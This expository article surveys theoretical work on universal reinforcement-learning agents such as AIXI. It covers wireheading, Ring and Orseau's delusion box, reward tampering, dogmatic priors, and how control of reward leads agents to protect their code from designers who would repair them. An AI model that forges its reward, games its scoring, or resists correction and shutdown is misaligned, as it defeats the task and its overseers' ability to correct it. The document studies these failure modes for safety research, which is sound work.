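# Reward as part of the environment: universal-agent arguments that advanced agents take control of their own reward

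## Reinforcement learning, universal agents and where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a number that scores how well it is doing. The program is the agent, the number is the reward, and everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Engineers have used the method to build champion players of Go and poker and to control the plasma in fusion reactors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it has also been used to teach large language models mathematics and coding.

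The designer hopes that an agent which collects a lot of reward will do the intended task along the way. Since 2011 a small group of theorists has asked whether this would still happen if the agent became very capable. The reward comes from a source such as a sensor, a scoring program or a person who judges the result. An agent that can act on the world may be able to act on this source too, and several of the theorists argue that a capable enough agent would take control of its reward this way instead of earning it. They have also proposed agents that would have no incentive to do this. Most of this work is mathematical and concerns idealised agents, so its conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions made about those agents.

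### The basic loop

The standard textbook of the field, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes the loop between agent and environment in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward, which is always a single number. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given what has happened so far. A good policy maximises the sum of rewards over time, even if that means a smaller next reward. Since outcomes are usually uncertain, the agent maximises the expected sum, which is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

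The horizon is how far ahead the sum of rewards extends. A game of chess has a natural end, but for an agent that runs indefinitely the designer has to choose a fixed lifetime, a window that moves along with the agent, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times as much as a reward now. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that no choice is uniquely right. The choice matters for the arguments that follow because taking over a source of reward may give the agent less reward now and make up for it only over many later steps.

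### AIXI in one line

Many of the arguments concern AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment except that some computer program could generate it. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ (a camera image, say) and a reward rₖ, until its lifetime ends at cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

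$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a hypothesis about the world. When the universal computer U runs q on the actions a₁ to aₘ, it prints a complete sequence of observations and rewards. AIXI keeps every program whose output agrees with the history so far and gives it the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A hypothesis ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that contradict the history from the sum.

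The rest of the formula describes planning. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the end of the agent's life to the action it has to choose now. Each sum averages over what the environment might send, and each maximum corresponds to the agent picking its best action.

No computer can run this, since the sum covers all programs, though a program can approach the answer in the limit. Hutter reports that one scaled-down approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker without being given the rules. AIXI serves mainly as a limiting case, and Genewein and colleagues, a group largely at Google DeepMind that includes Hutter, still describe it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They call it optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over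 all computable environments, with the weights above, although another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The term "universal agent" covers AIXI and its relatives, which plan in the same way over all computable environments but may maximise something other than reward.

### Reward agents and utility agents

Hutter's formula contains no chess and no other task. It contains r, a number that arrives. To show what difference this makes, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, cut the problem down to one action followed by one reward. (Wireheading is getting high reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.) Let s be the state of the world after the action, including both the chessboard and the agent's sensors. Let B(s | a) be the probability the agent assigns to reaching state s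 if it takes action a, and B(r | s) the probability it assigns to receiving reward r in that state. A reward agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,\Big[\sum_{r}r\cdot B(r\mid s)\Big]$$

and a utility agent the action with the highest value of

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

where u is a function that assigns a number to each state of the world. Both agents use the same beliefs about what their actions will bring about. The reward agent then averages the number it expects to receive, while the utility agent averages the worth of the state itself, and r does not occur in its formula at all.

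Suppose the agent can win 60% of its chess games and loses the rest. It could instead use a game to rewire its reward sensor to always report +1, but it would then be certain to lose that game.

| Action | On the board | At the sensor | Value for the reward agent | Value for the utility agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play on | 60% win, 40% loss | reports the true result | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rewire the sensor | certain loss | always reports +1 | 1 | −1 |

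The two agents behave identically unless an action can make the sensor's report differ from the game's result. If a failed attempt at rewiring the sensor counts as an ordinary loss, the reward agent prefers to rewire it whenever the chance of success exceeds its chance of winning the game, here 60%. An agent that won every game would therefore gain nothing by rewiring.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of this for agents that act over many steps. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one manipulating action is available in every state and always brings a reward of 1, and that honest work brings an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1. Manipulating at every step then earns 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, and no policy can earn more. A single step of honest work earns at most r_task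 in expectation, and even perfect play afterwards adds at most γ/(1−γ). Manipulation is therefore better by at least 1 − r_task in every state and for any discount factor. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, which exclude agents whose manipulation might fail or might prompt someone to switch them off.

Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to the two answers people give to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a thought experiment about a device that offers perfect delusions and leaves its user useless to the real world. The reward agent would plug itself in, whereas the utility agent would not. The utility agent is harder to specify, however, because its designers have to write down u, and nobody knows how to do that for a goal such as making people happy. The function must also work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which its designers may be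 unable to read if the agent uses a neural network. The designers of a reward agent only have to give it reward in proportion to how satisfied they are.

### Where the reward comes from

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent and an environment. The agent sends an action to the environment, which returns a situation and a reward. Sutton and Barto write that rewards are presumably computed inside the physical bodies of animals and robots, but they still treat that computation as outside the agent. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, and the agent must not be able to change the reward arbitrarily because the reward defines its task.

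Treating the reward as part of the environment is a sensible way to set up a learning problem, but it is a stipulation. It rules out an agent that simply decides what its reward will be. Because actions affect the environment, an agent could still control its reward by altering hardware, exploiting a security hole or persuading someone by email.

In a real system, the arrow stands for a piece of machinery. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a "reward process" that typically includes an implemented reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer, and some mechanism that collects sensory data for it. The process may also include a way for the user to update the function. The implemented function may differ from the intended one, which is the function the designer wanted. Everitt and Hutter's earlier model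 adds the route the reward takes to the agent. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state and issues an inner reward, which may be altered before it reaches the agent. Without distortion, the agent receives the same reward the principal issued. After the rewiring, it receives +1 whatever the judge issues. The sensors, computers, wires and people together make up the reward channel.

A person who judges the agent and assigns its reward is part of the reward channel, just as the cable is. Hutter imagined AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot, with a reward based partly on the state of its battery and body and partly on praise and punishment from teachers. He listed several behaviours to study, including that the robot might manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward. He thought it would probably not "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system, because that would lead to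 an early death and so to little reward in the long run. This argument depends on the hack shortening the agent's life, so it doesn't apply when the hack is harmless to the agent.

### What may lie inside the world

The tampering argument often appears with a more general criticism of AIXI, that it stands outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but never supposes that the game is simulating the player. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The opposite is "embedded", which can describe the reward channel, the agent's code, or the agent's choice of policy.

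AIXI can represent an embedded reward channel, which is one that the agent's actions can affect. Its hypotheses include programs that simulate a room with a chessboard, a camera, a judge and a cable, and that output as reward whatever signal arrives at the end of the cable. In such a program, some sequences of actions move the robot's arm to the cable, and the rewards that follow are all +1. AIXI weights each program by its length, and if this one fits the history well enough, the planner will find those sequences. The program takes the actions as input and doesn't need to model how they are chosen, so AIXI can represent the room, the cable and the tampering without representing itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) model the agent's ability to alter its own inputs with a device they call a delusion box, and observe that a world that allows this is,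 for the agent, an environment like any other.

Embedded code is code that the environment can read, damage or rewrite. AIXI cannot represent this, because its formula assumes that it will go on choosing the best action until cycle m. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) model this possibility by giving the policy a time index. The policy at step t+1 is the policy at step t after the current state and action may have corrupted it. An agent that ignores this possibility can still foresee the gain from tampering, but it may misjudge the harm to itself, for instance if it opens its own casing to get at the cable.

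The choice of policy is embedded if the decision itself is an event in the world that the world's laws produce and that other agents may predict or duplicate. This creates a logical problem for AIXI, which considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues conclude in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that the usual guarantees therefore fail when AIXI's environment contains another AIXI. Several modified versions of AIXI address the problem.

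The argument that agents would tamper with their reward requires only an embedded reward channel. Some researchers nevertheless class tampering as a problem of embedded agents generally. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) connects wireheading with agents that can modify their own internal parts, and Everitt and colleagues remark that tampering is an embedded-agency problem if one regards the reward process as part of the agent. The classification depends largely on where one draws the line between agent and environment. If the scoring program is part of the agent, the agent has to be inside the world before it can edit the program. Sutton and Barto assign the program to the environment, in which case AIXI's hypotheses already cover it.

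### Wireheading, tampering and hacking

Researchers use several terms for failures involving reward, and they use them inconsistently. "Wireheading" goes back to 1954 experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats. The rats could stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a button, and they kept pressing it to the point of neglecting food and sleep. Like the rats, the chess agent with the rewired sensor triggers its own reward directly.

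"Reward tampering" is somewhat broader. Everitt and colleagues use it for any improper influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward, whether on the reward function or on the information the function receives. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. An agent can also tamper without forging a signal, by keeping its designers from correcting a mistaken reward function.

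"Reward hacking" is the broadest term and means getting reward in any unintended way, including ways that leave the reward channel untouched. For example, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The sensors and scoring program would work as built, but the designer would have rewarded the wrong thing.

Some cases are hard to classify as either reward hacking or reward tampering. In one experiment, a robot gripper learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. Africa and Ting give this as an example of reward hacking in the ordinary sense. One could equally say that the gripper interfered with the reward process's observations, which would make it tampering. Usage is still inconsistent in 2026. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward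 Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses "wireheading" and "reward tampering" as two names for direct manipulation of the reward channel, while *Alignment Tampering* (2026) distinguishes tampering from reward hacking and gives long-winded and flattering answers from language models as examples of reward hacking.

The terms should be kept separate because the remedies differ. For the program that hoards pieces, Africa and Ting would advise specifying the reward better. No specification helps against an agent that can tamper with the cable, because even with a perfect reward function, the agent receives whatever the cable delivers. For that case, Africa and Ting call for designs in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

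## The delusion box: agents that can rewrite their own inputs

In the chess example, the agent could tamper with one sensor. In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked more generally what a universal agent would do if it could write anything it liked onto its own inputs. AlexMennen (2013), in a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar, earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The entry links to a post on the SL4 mailing list, probably from January 2005, since its archive folder is numbered 0501. Ring and Orseau contributed a model for comparing several kinds of agent, including some that receive no reward.

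### How the box works

The model splits the agent's environment into two parts. The inner environment holds everything the designer cares about, such as the chessboard and the judge. The delusion box stands between the inner environment and the agent, and every observation has to pass through it:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here oᵉ is the observation that the inner environment produces at step t, d is the program the box is running, and o is what the agent receives. Each action the agent chooses consists of a program d for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start the box runs the identity function, which passes observations through unchanged.

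Two features of this set-up let the agent forge its inputs with little downside. Because the agent sends both components at once, programming the box takes no extra time. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so nobody there can respond to it directly.

They then place four universal agents in this world. All four plan as AIXI does, but differ in the utility they assign to a history and in which future steps they count.

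| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | the reward received, from 0 to 1 | the next m steps, equally | yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations first satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | all, each worth half as much as the one before | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of the next input, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally | yes |
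| Knowledge-seeking | minus the total prior weight of the hypotheses that still fit the history | only the step m steps ahead | not consistently |

All four agents score a record of what they have done and received, not the state of the world, so none of them is a utility agent, even though the paper uses the term "utility function". If the goal-seeking agent's goal is a tidy room, a sequence of camera images of a tidy room satisfies that goal.

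### The reward agent's threshold

The reward is part of the observation, so the reward agent can set the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Whether this is worth doing depends on the probability P that the agent assigns to the box existing. Let r be the average reward per step that the agent expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

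Suppose the agent tries to use the box. It receives a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so the value of trying is at least P per step.

Suppose it declines. If the box exists, it receives r on average. If there is no box, it receives at most 1. The value of declining is at most

$$P\cdot r+(1-P)\cdot 1 \;=\; 1-P(1-r)$$

The agent is sure to use the box once the lowest possible value of trying exceeds the highest possible value of declining:

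$$P>1-P(1-r)\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;P\,(2-r)>1\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The threshold is 0.50 for an agent that earns nothing without the box (r = 0), 0.67 for r = 0.5, and 0.91 for r = 0.9. It reaches 1 only when r = 1. The threshold rises with r because an agent that already does well at its task has less to gain from the box, so it needs to be more confident.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent whose P lies below 1/(2 − r) may still use the box. Both bounds favor honest behavior, because the derivation assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that a world without a box would have paid an honest agent the full reward. A real agent may well switch at a lower probability. For the chess agent that wins 60% of its games, with rewards rescaled so that a loss counts 0 and a win 1, the formula guarantees tampering only above a probability of 0.71,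 but the agent already switches at 0.60. The gap can be much larger. In the delusion-box model the agent sends an ordinary action along with its program, so a program that does nothing may not reduce its reward. If a failed attempt leaves the honest reward intact, any probability above zero is enough. Ring and Orseau accordingly write that the agent uses the box "no later than" the threshold.

Once the box delivers a reward of 1 at every step, all ordinary actions have the same value, so the planner breaks the tie, in this model by alphabetical order. The agent neglects its task, but it has no reason to harm anyone unless it could lose the box, for instance if somebody rewrote its code. Ring and Orseau treat that possibility separately.

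### Agents without a reward signal

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success with every step of delay, so it favors quick routes. Let n be the length of the shortest run of observations that would satisfy the goal, and l the number of steps the agent needs to bring those observations about without the box. Using the box to feed itself the n observations directly is worth at least P · 2⁻ⁿ, while reaching the goal without the box is worth 2⁻ˡ. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. If the goal takes ten steps without the box and three with it, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or less than 1%. This agent needs far less evidence than the reward agent because it discounts delay so steeply.

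The argument for the prediction-seeking agent depends on how many mistakes it must make to learn something. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight of hypotheses, so if the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the agent makes roughly −log₂ w errors before it settles. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while all environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰. The agent needs about 100 errors to identify its exact environment, but only about 20 to learn that it contains a box. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to emit a predictable sequence and makes no more errors.

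Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and see the world as it is, because only its reward has to be false. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must also replace their observations, so they no longer see the world as it is. Ring and Orseau find these two agents closer to human drug use.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains when its inputs rule out hypotheses, but inputs it has written itself rule out very little. Every world with a delusion box would return the same forged sequence, so forged inputs can never reduce the total weight of the remaining hypotheses below the combined weight of those worlds. The agent can rule out more by observing the inner environment, which it cannot do while the box is overwriting its observations. The claim is weaker than the other three in two respects. It concerns an ideal version of the agent that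 already knows the true environment when it plans, and the authors only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also write that the agent will not "consistently" use the box, which leaves room for occasional use.

They nevertheless suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) objects that this agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers want a way to prevent self-delusion in agents built for many purposes. An agent whose only goal is to learn would not, for example, have the goal of winning at chess or tidying a room.

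Randomness can also trap some knowledge-seeking agents. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small working versions of AIXI and its relatives and ran them in a grid maze. One square held a dispenser that gave reward at random, with probability 3/4. Two knowledge-seeking agents that sought unpredictable inputs settled on the dispenser and stopped exploring, because its rewards were the only thing left they could not predict. A third agent, which measured how much each input changed its beliefs, did not get stuck. In Ring and Orseau's environments, which are deterministic programs, every surprise eliminates some hypotheses. Where there is real noise, an agent can be surprised forever without learning anything, so a delusion box that could generate noise would presumably attract agents like the two that settled on the dispenser.

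### What the argument takes for granted

The most important premise is that utility depends on the agent's inputs, but this is not quite sufficient. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends on its history of inputs, yet no history it could write for itself would score well. The conclusion also requires that the agent can raise its score by feeding itself the right data, which is true of scores based on reward, goals defined by observations, or correct predictions. A better procedure for optimising the same score does not help. Ring and Orseau note in a footnote that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful, would not stop the agent from using the box. Hibbard instead changes the score, defining utility on the agent's learned model of the environment.

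Whether to call all of this wireheading is partly a matter of taste. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the box a precise analogy to the rats with electrodes when the agent has a reward signal, and a natural extrapolation when it doesn't.

A second premise is that the agent has explored enough for P to be "as high as needed". Ring and Orseau assume this, although the learning agent does not know at the outset that part of its action goes to a box. The algebra behind the threshold is sound, but it does not show that P ever gets that high. Hibbard addresses this by saying that exploration can push P as close to 1 as one likes, which does not show that the agent will explore in that way. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for something more rigorous. Hibbard likewise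 notes that the arguments "are not complete proofs", despite their formal appearance.

The same assumption is built into the best-known demonstration of the effect, which also comes from Aslanides. The maze contains a blue square that, once visited, replaces every later reward with the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent, an approximation of AIXI that plans six steps ahead, at first searches for the dispenser. When the blue square comes within six steps, it abandons the search and heads straight there. Afterwards every action is equally good, and it does nothing useful again. Since the agent changed course before it had stood on the square, its model of the maze must already have included what the square does. The demonstration therefore shows how a reward agent plans once it knows about such an opportunity, but not how it would find out. Ring and Orseau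 cap the reward at 1, whereas a reward of 10¹⁶ would justify the trip even if the agent gave the square only a very small probability of working.

### Whether a universal agent must find the box

Hibbard points out that the delusion-box arguments work for any prior, not just AIXI's. But the prior strongly affects whether an agent explores enough to satisfy their premise. Program lengths set AIXI's weights, and they depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine. For pure prediction this choice hardly matters, because switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

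Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". Pick any computable policy π and a small number ε, say 0.01. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior, and let ν be a world that behaves just as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π, and that pays zero reward forever after the first deviation. Now mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is a universal prior. The agent's confidence in ν is 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. As long as the agent follows π, both components make identical predictions, so no observation can change that confidence. Deviating from π is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), slightly less than 0.01. The agent will therefore stick to π whenever it expects π to bring a reward of more than 0.01, where the maximum is 1.

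Leike and Hutter's theorem applies to the delusion box, although they do not discuss it. Let π be the policy of working at the assigned task and leaving the box on its identity function. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior assigns a probability of at most about 1% to worlds in which it would gain by forging its reward. It works honestly, without ever testing this belief, for as long as the work brings more than a negligible reward, even if a working box is available the whole time. Ring and Orseau's threshold remains valid, but the agent never reaches it. With a different choice of π, the same theorem shows that a universal agent would start programming the box at once, without any evidence that the box exists.

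Aslanides reproduced the effect in his maze. He gave the agent a strong belief that the squares next to it were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run.

The "indifference prior" applies to agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Every program begins with m extra bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's first m actions before passing them to the rest of the program. All scramblings carry equal weight, so every course of action leads to the same mixture of futures. Every policy is then optimal, and whether AIXI uses the delusion box depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

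Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and the indifference prior has to be tailored to the agent's lifetime, so one could object that nobody would choose them. But "natural" is hard to define here. One proposal is to require that an ordinary machine be easy to simulate on the suspect one. The dogmatic machine does well on this test, since the simulation takes only about seven extra bits when ε = 0.01. The reverse simulation is also short if the policy π is simple. Any such test also needs a reference machine, and choosing one raises the same question again. These results don't make it likely that a real agent would overlook a way to control its reward. But they show that "AIXI would use the delusion box" is not a theorem about AIXI alone, since it also requires a prior that doesn't discourage the agent from exploring.

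The underlying difficulty is that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of what it does, but not necessarily of what it never tries. Orseau's 2010 paper *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, which Ring and Orseau cite for their proof technique, had already proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense. But the agent's behaviour does converge to the best possible if it considers only worlds whose full state it can see and in which no mistake is permanent, and if it looks further and further ahead over time.

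The usual general remedy is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This can be slow. In 50 runs of such an agent in the maze, Aslanides never saw it find the dispenser within the first 50 steps. Leike and Hutter discuss another design, BayesExp, whose average performance converges to the optimum whatever the prior, but which takes exploratory actions that the agent itself expects to be very dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. In a world with a permanently available delusion box, the optimum is a reward of 1 at every step, so an agent with this guarantee must end up using the box almost all the time unless it can earn nearly the full reward without it.

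## When the agent's own code is also part of the world

An agent that has set its delusion box to deliver the maximum reward forever can't get any more reward. In the model described so far, that reward is also secure, because nothing in the environment can access the agent's program. But a real program runs on a computer that people can switch off, reprogram or damage. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau therefore move the agent's code into the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it.

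At each step the agent now outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action and proposed code for its next step. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run, which may differ from the proposal. An infinitely fast computer outside the world executes this code, so the agent never runs short of computing time, though it can lose its program. The agent evaluates an action by working out what would happen if the returned code then took over, so it can foresee that a badly rewritten successor would earn less.

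### The survival agent

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which has no task. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. Like the reward agent, it weights the next m steps equally.

Their Statement 5 is that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose action 1 is harmless, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. Once the agent gives enough weight to this hypothesis, it never chooses action 0 again, so it would never find out if that action later became harmless.

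Statement 6 concerns a reward agent that has a delusion box and can lose its code. It holds under two special conditions:

- The environment can replace the agent's code with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, keeps itself in place and makes the box output zero.
- The agent can forge its reward and still see everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

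Under these conditions, a reward agent that already knows the true environment behaves exactly like a survival agent with the same knowledge. It keeps the box set to a reward of 1 while its original code is running, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton is running. The survival agent scores itself the same way, by whether its code is intact at each step.

A small calculation shows why control of reward leads to self-preservation. Suppose an honest agent earns 0.6 per step and looks 100 steps ahead. It can raise this to 0.7, but with a 10% risk of losing its code at once. The expected reward is 0.9 × 70 = 63 if it takes the risk and 60 if it doesn't, so it takes the risk for the sake of its task. An agent with the box running already gets the maximum reward of 1 per step and expects 100. Only the number of steps can still vary, so no improvement can compensate for a risk to its code. The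 threats include designers who notice that the agent has stopped working and want to repair it. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might look for safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

Both conditions matter. The reward agent protects its code only because no other available program would keep the reward coming. If the environment could instead install a program that did nothing except keep the box at 1, the reward agent would lose nothing by being overwritten, though a survival agent would still lose everything. The second condition lets the reward agent watch for danger while its reward is forged. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because looking at the real world exposes it to prediction errors, but not looking leaves it unable to see threats. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to stay intact, but according to Statement 7 it does not reduce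 to a survival agent, because merely staying intact teaches it nothing.

Ring and Orseau think the equivalence between the reward agent and the survival agent holds more widely, "under reasonable circumstances". But their argument covers only the special case, and they assume without proof that an agent that has to learn its environment will end up behaving the same way.

### Death as missing probability

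The simpleton brings zero reward forever. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that AIXI also assigns death a value of zero, even though no one specified that value.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some programs stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to all possible next percepts (a percept is an observation with its reward) may add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a defective distribution a semimeasure. After a history h and an action a, the shortfall under a semimeasure ν is

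$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over all percepts e. Martin and colleagues interpret L as the probability that the agent dies. No percept arrives, and since the agent chooses each action in response to a percept, it never acts again. They prove that the agent values this outcome exactly as it would value a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. The reason is that expected reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, and a missing percept adds as little to it as a reward of zero.

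The value of death therefore stays at 0 even if the designers shift the rest of the reward scale. Suppose an agent plays one game of chess per step and wins 40% of its games, with no draws. It can play on forever or take an action certain to kill it. The table gives the average value per step.

| Reward scale | Play on | Die | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1, loss 0 | 0.4 | 0 | play on |
| Win +1, loss −1 | −0.2 | 0 | die |
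| Win +1, loss −1, and an explicit death state with reward −1 | −0.2 | −1 | play on |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 would not affect any choice, because the value of every option would change in the same way. Here the value of death stays at 0 while the other values shift. Martin and colleagues prove what an agent that knows its environment does in the clear-cut cases. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome on the usual 0 to 1 scale and the best on the shifted one.

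Lowering an agent's rewards can make it risk death even when they all stay positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 first kills the agent with probability 1/2 and gives a reward of 2 if it survives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Subtracting 0.6 from every reward changes these values to 0.4 and 1.4/3, or about 0.47, so the agent chooses action 2 and accepts an even chance of death at every step. A constant added to all rewards matters in proportion to how long the agent expects to live, so lowering all rewards makes the agent more reckless, and raising them has the opposite effect.

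An agent with a working delusion box would have no reason to defend itself if rewards ran from −1 to 0, because the most the box could deliver is 0 forever, which is also the value of death. Its drive for self-preservation therefore depends on the reward range its designers chose. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, by building an agent that would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to superintelligence. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die would be hard.

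Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that stops making predictions may simply be a poor hypothesis, and they know of no strong argument that such failures coincide with real danger to the agent. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and valuing each policy as if that probability went to the worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the result is the same as before, because the worst continuation gives no reward. But adding a constant to every reward no longer changes which policy is best, because it raises the value of every continuation, including the worst, by the same amount. In the perilous environment, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and beats action 1 both before and after the subtraction. Wyeth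 and Hutter add that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

### What survival teaches

Another problem is that an agent can learn how dangerous its world is only from the steps it survives. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 10% risk of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, the agent puts the odds of the dangerous hypothesis at 0.9²⁰ to 1. Its confidence in that hypothesis has fallen to about 11%, even if the hypothesis is true, because only the agent's own death could count as evidence for it. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it actually follows goes to zero, whatever the real risk is.

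AIXI can still believe that other actions would be fatal. If it can either step off a cliff or stay safe, it never steps off, so its experience never weakens its belief that the fall would kill it. It becomes overconfident only about risks that it keeps taking and surviving. This casts doubt on Ring and Orseau's expectation that a learning reward agent will come to behave like the ideal survivor, at least where threats are random and death is final. Such an agent might guard its code less and less the longer it survived.

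### Agents computed by their environment

In Ring and Orseau's 2011 model, a computer outside the world still runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that computer in two stages. A "space-embedded" agent's code and memory are both in the environment, which can alter them. The environment also computes a "space-time embedded" agent, so the agent has only as much memory and computing time as the environment provides. Such an agent amounts to a set of bits that change according to the same laws as everything else.

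This leaves no separate actions or observations. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, ρ a probabilistic model of the universe, u a utility function and γₜ the weight of step t. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

There is no maximum inside the formula, because nobody intervenes after the start. The only choice is the initial program π₁, which the programmers select from all programs up to a certain length.

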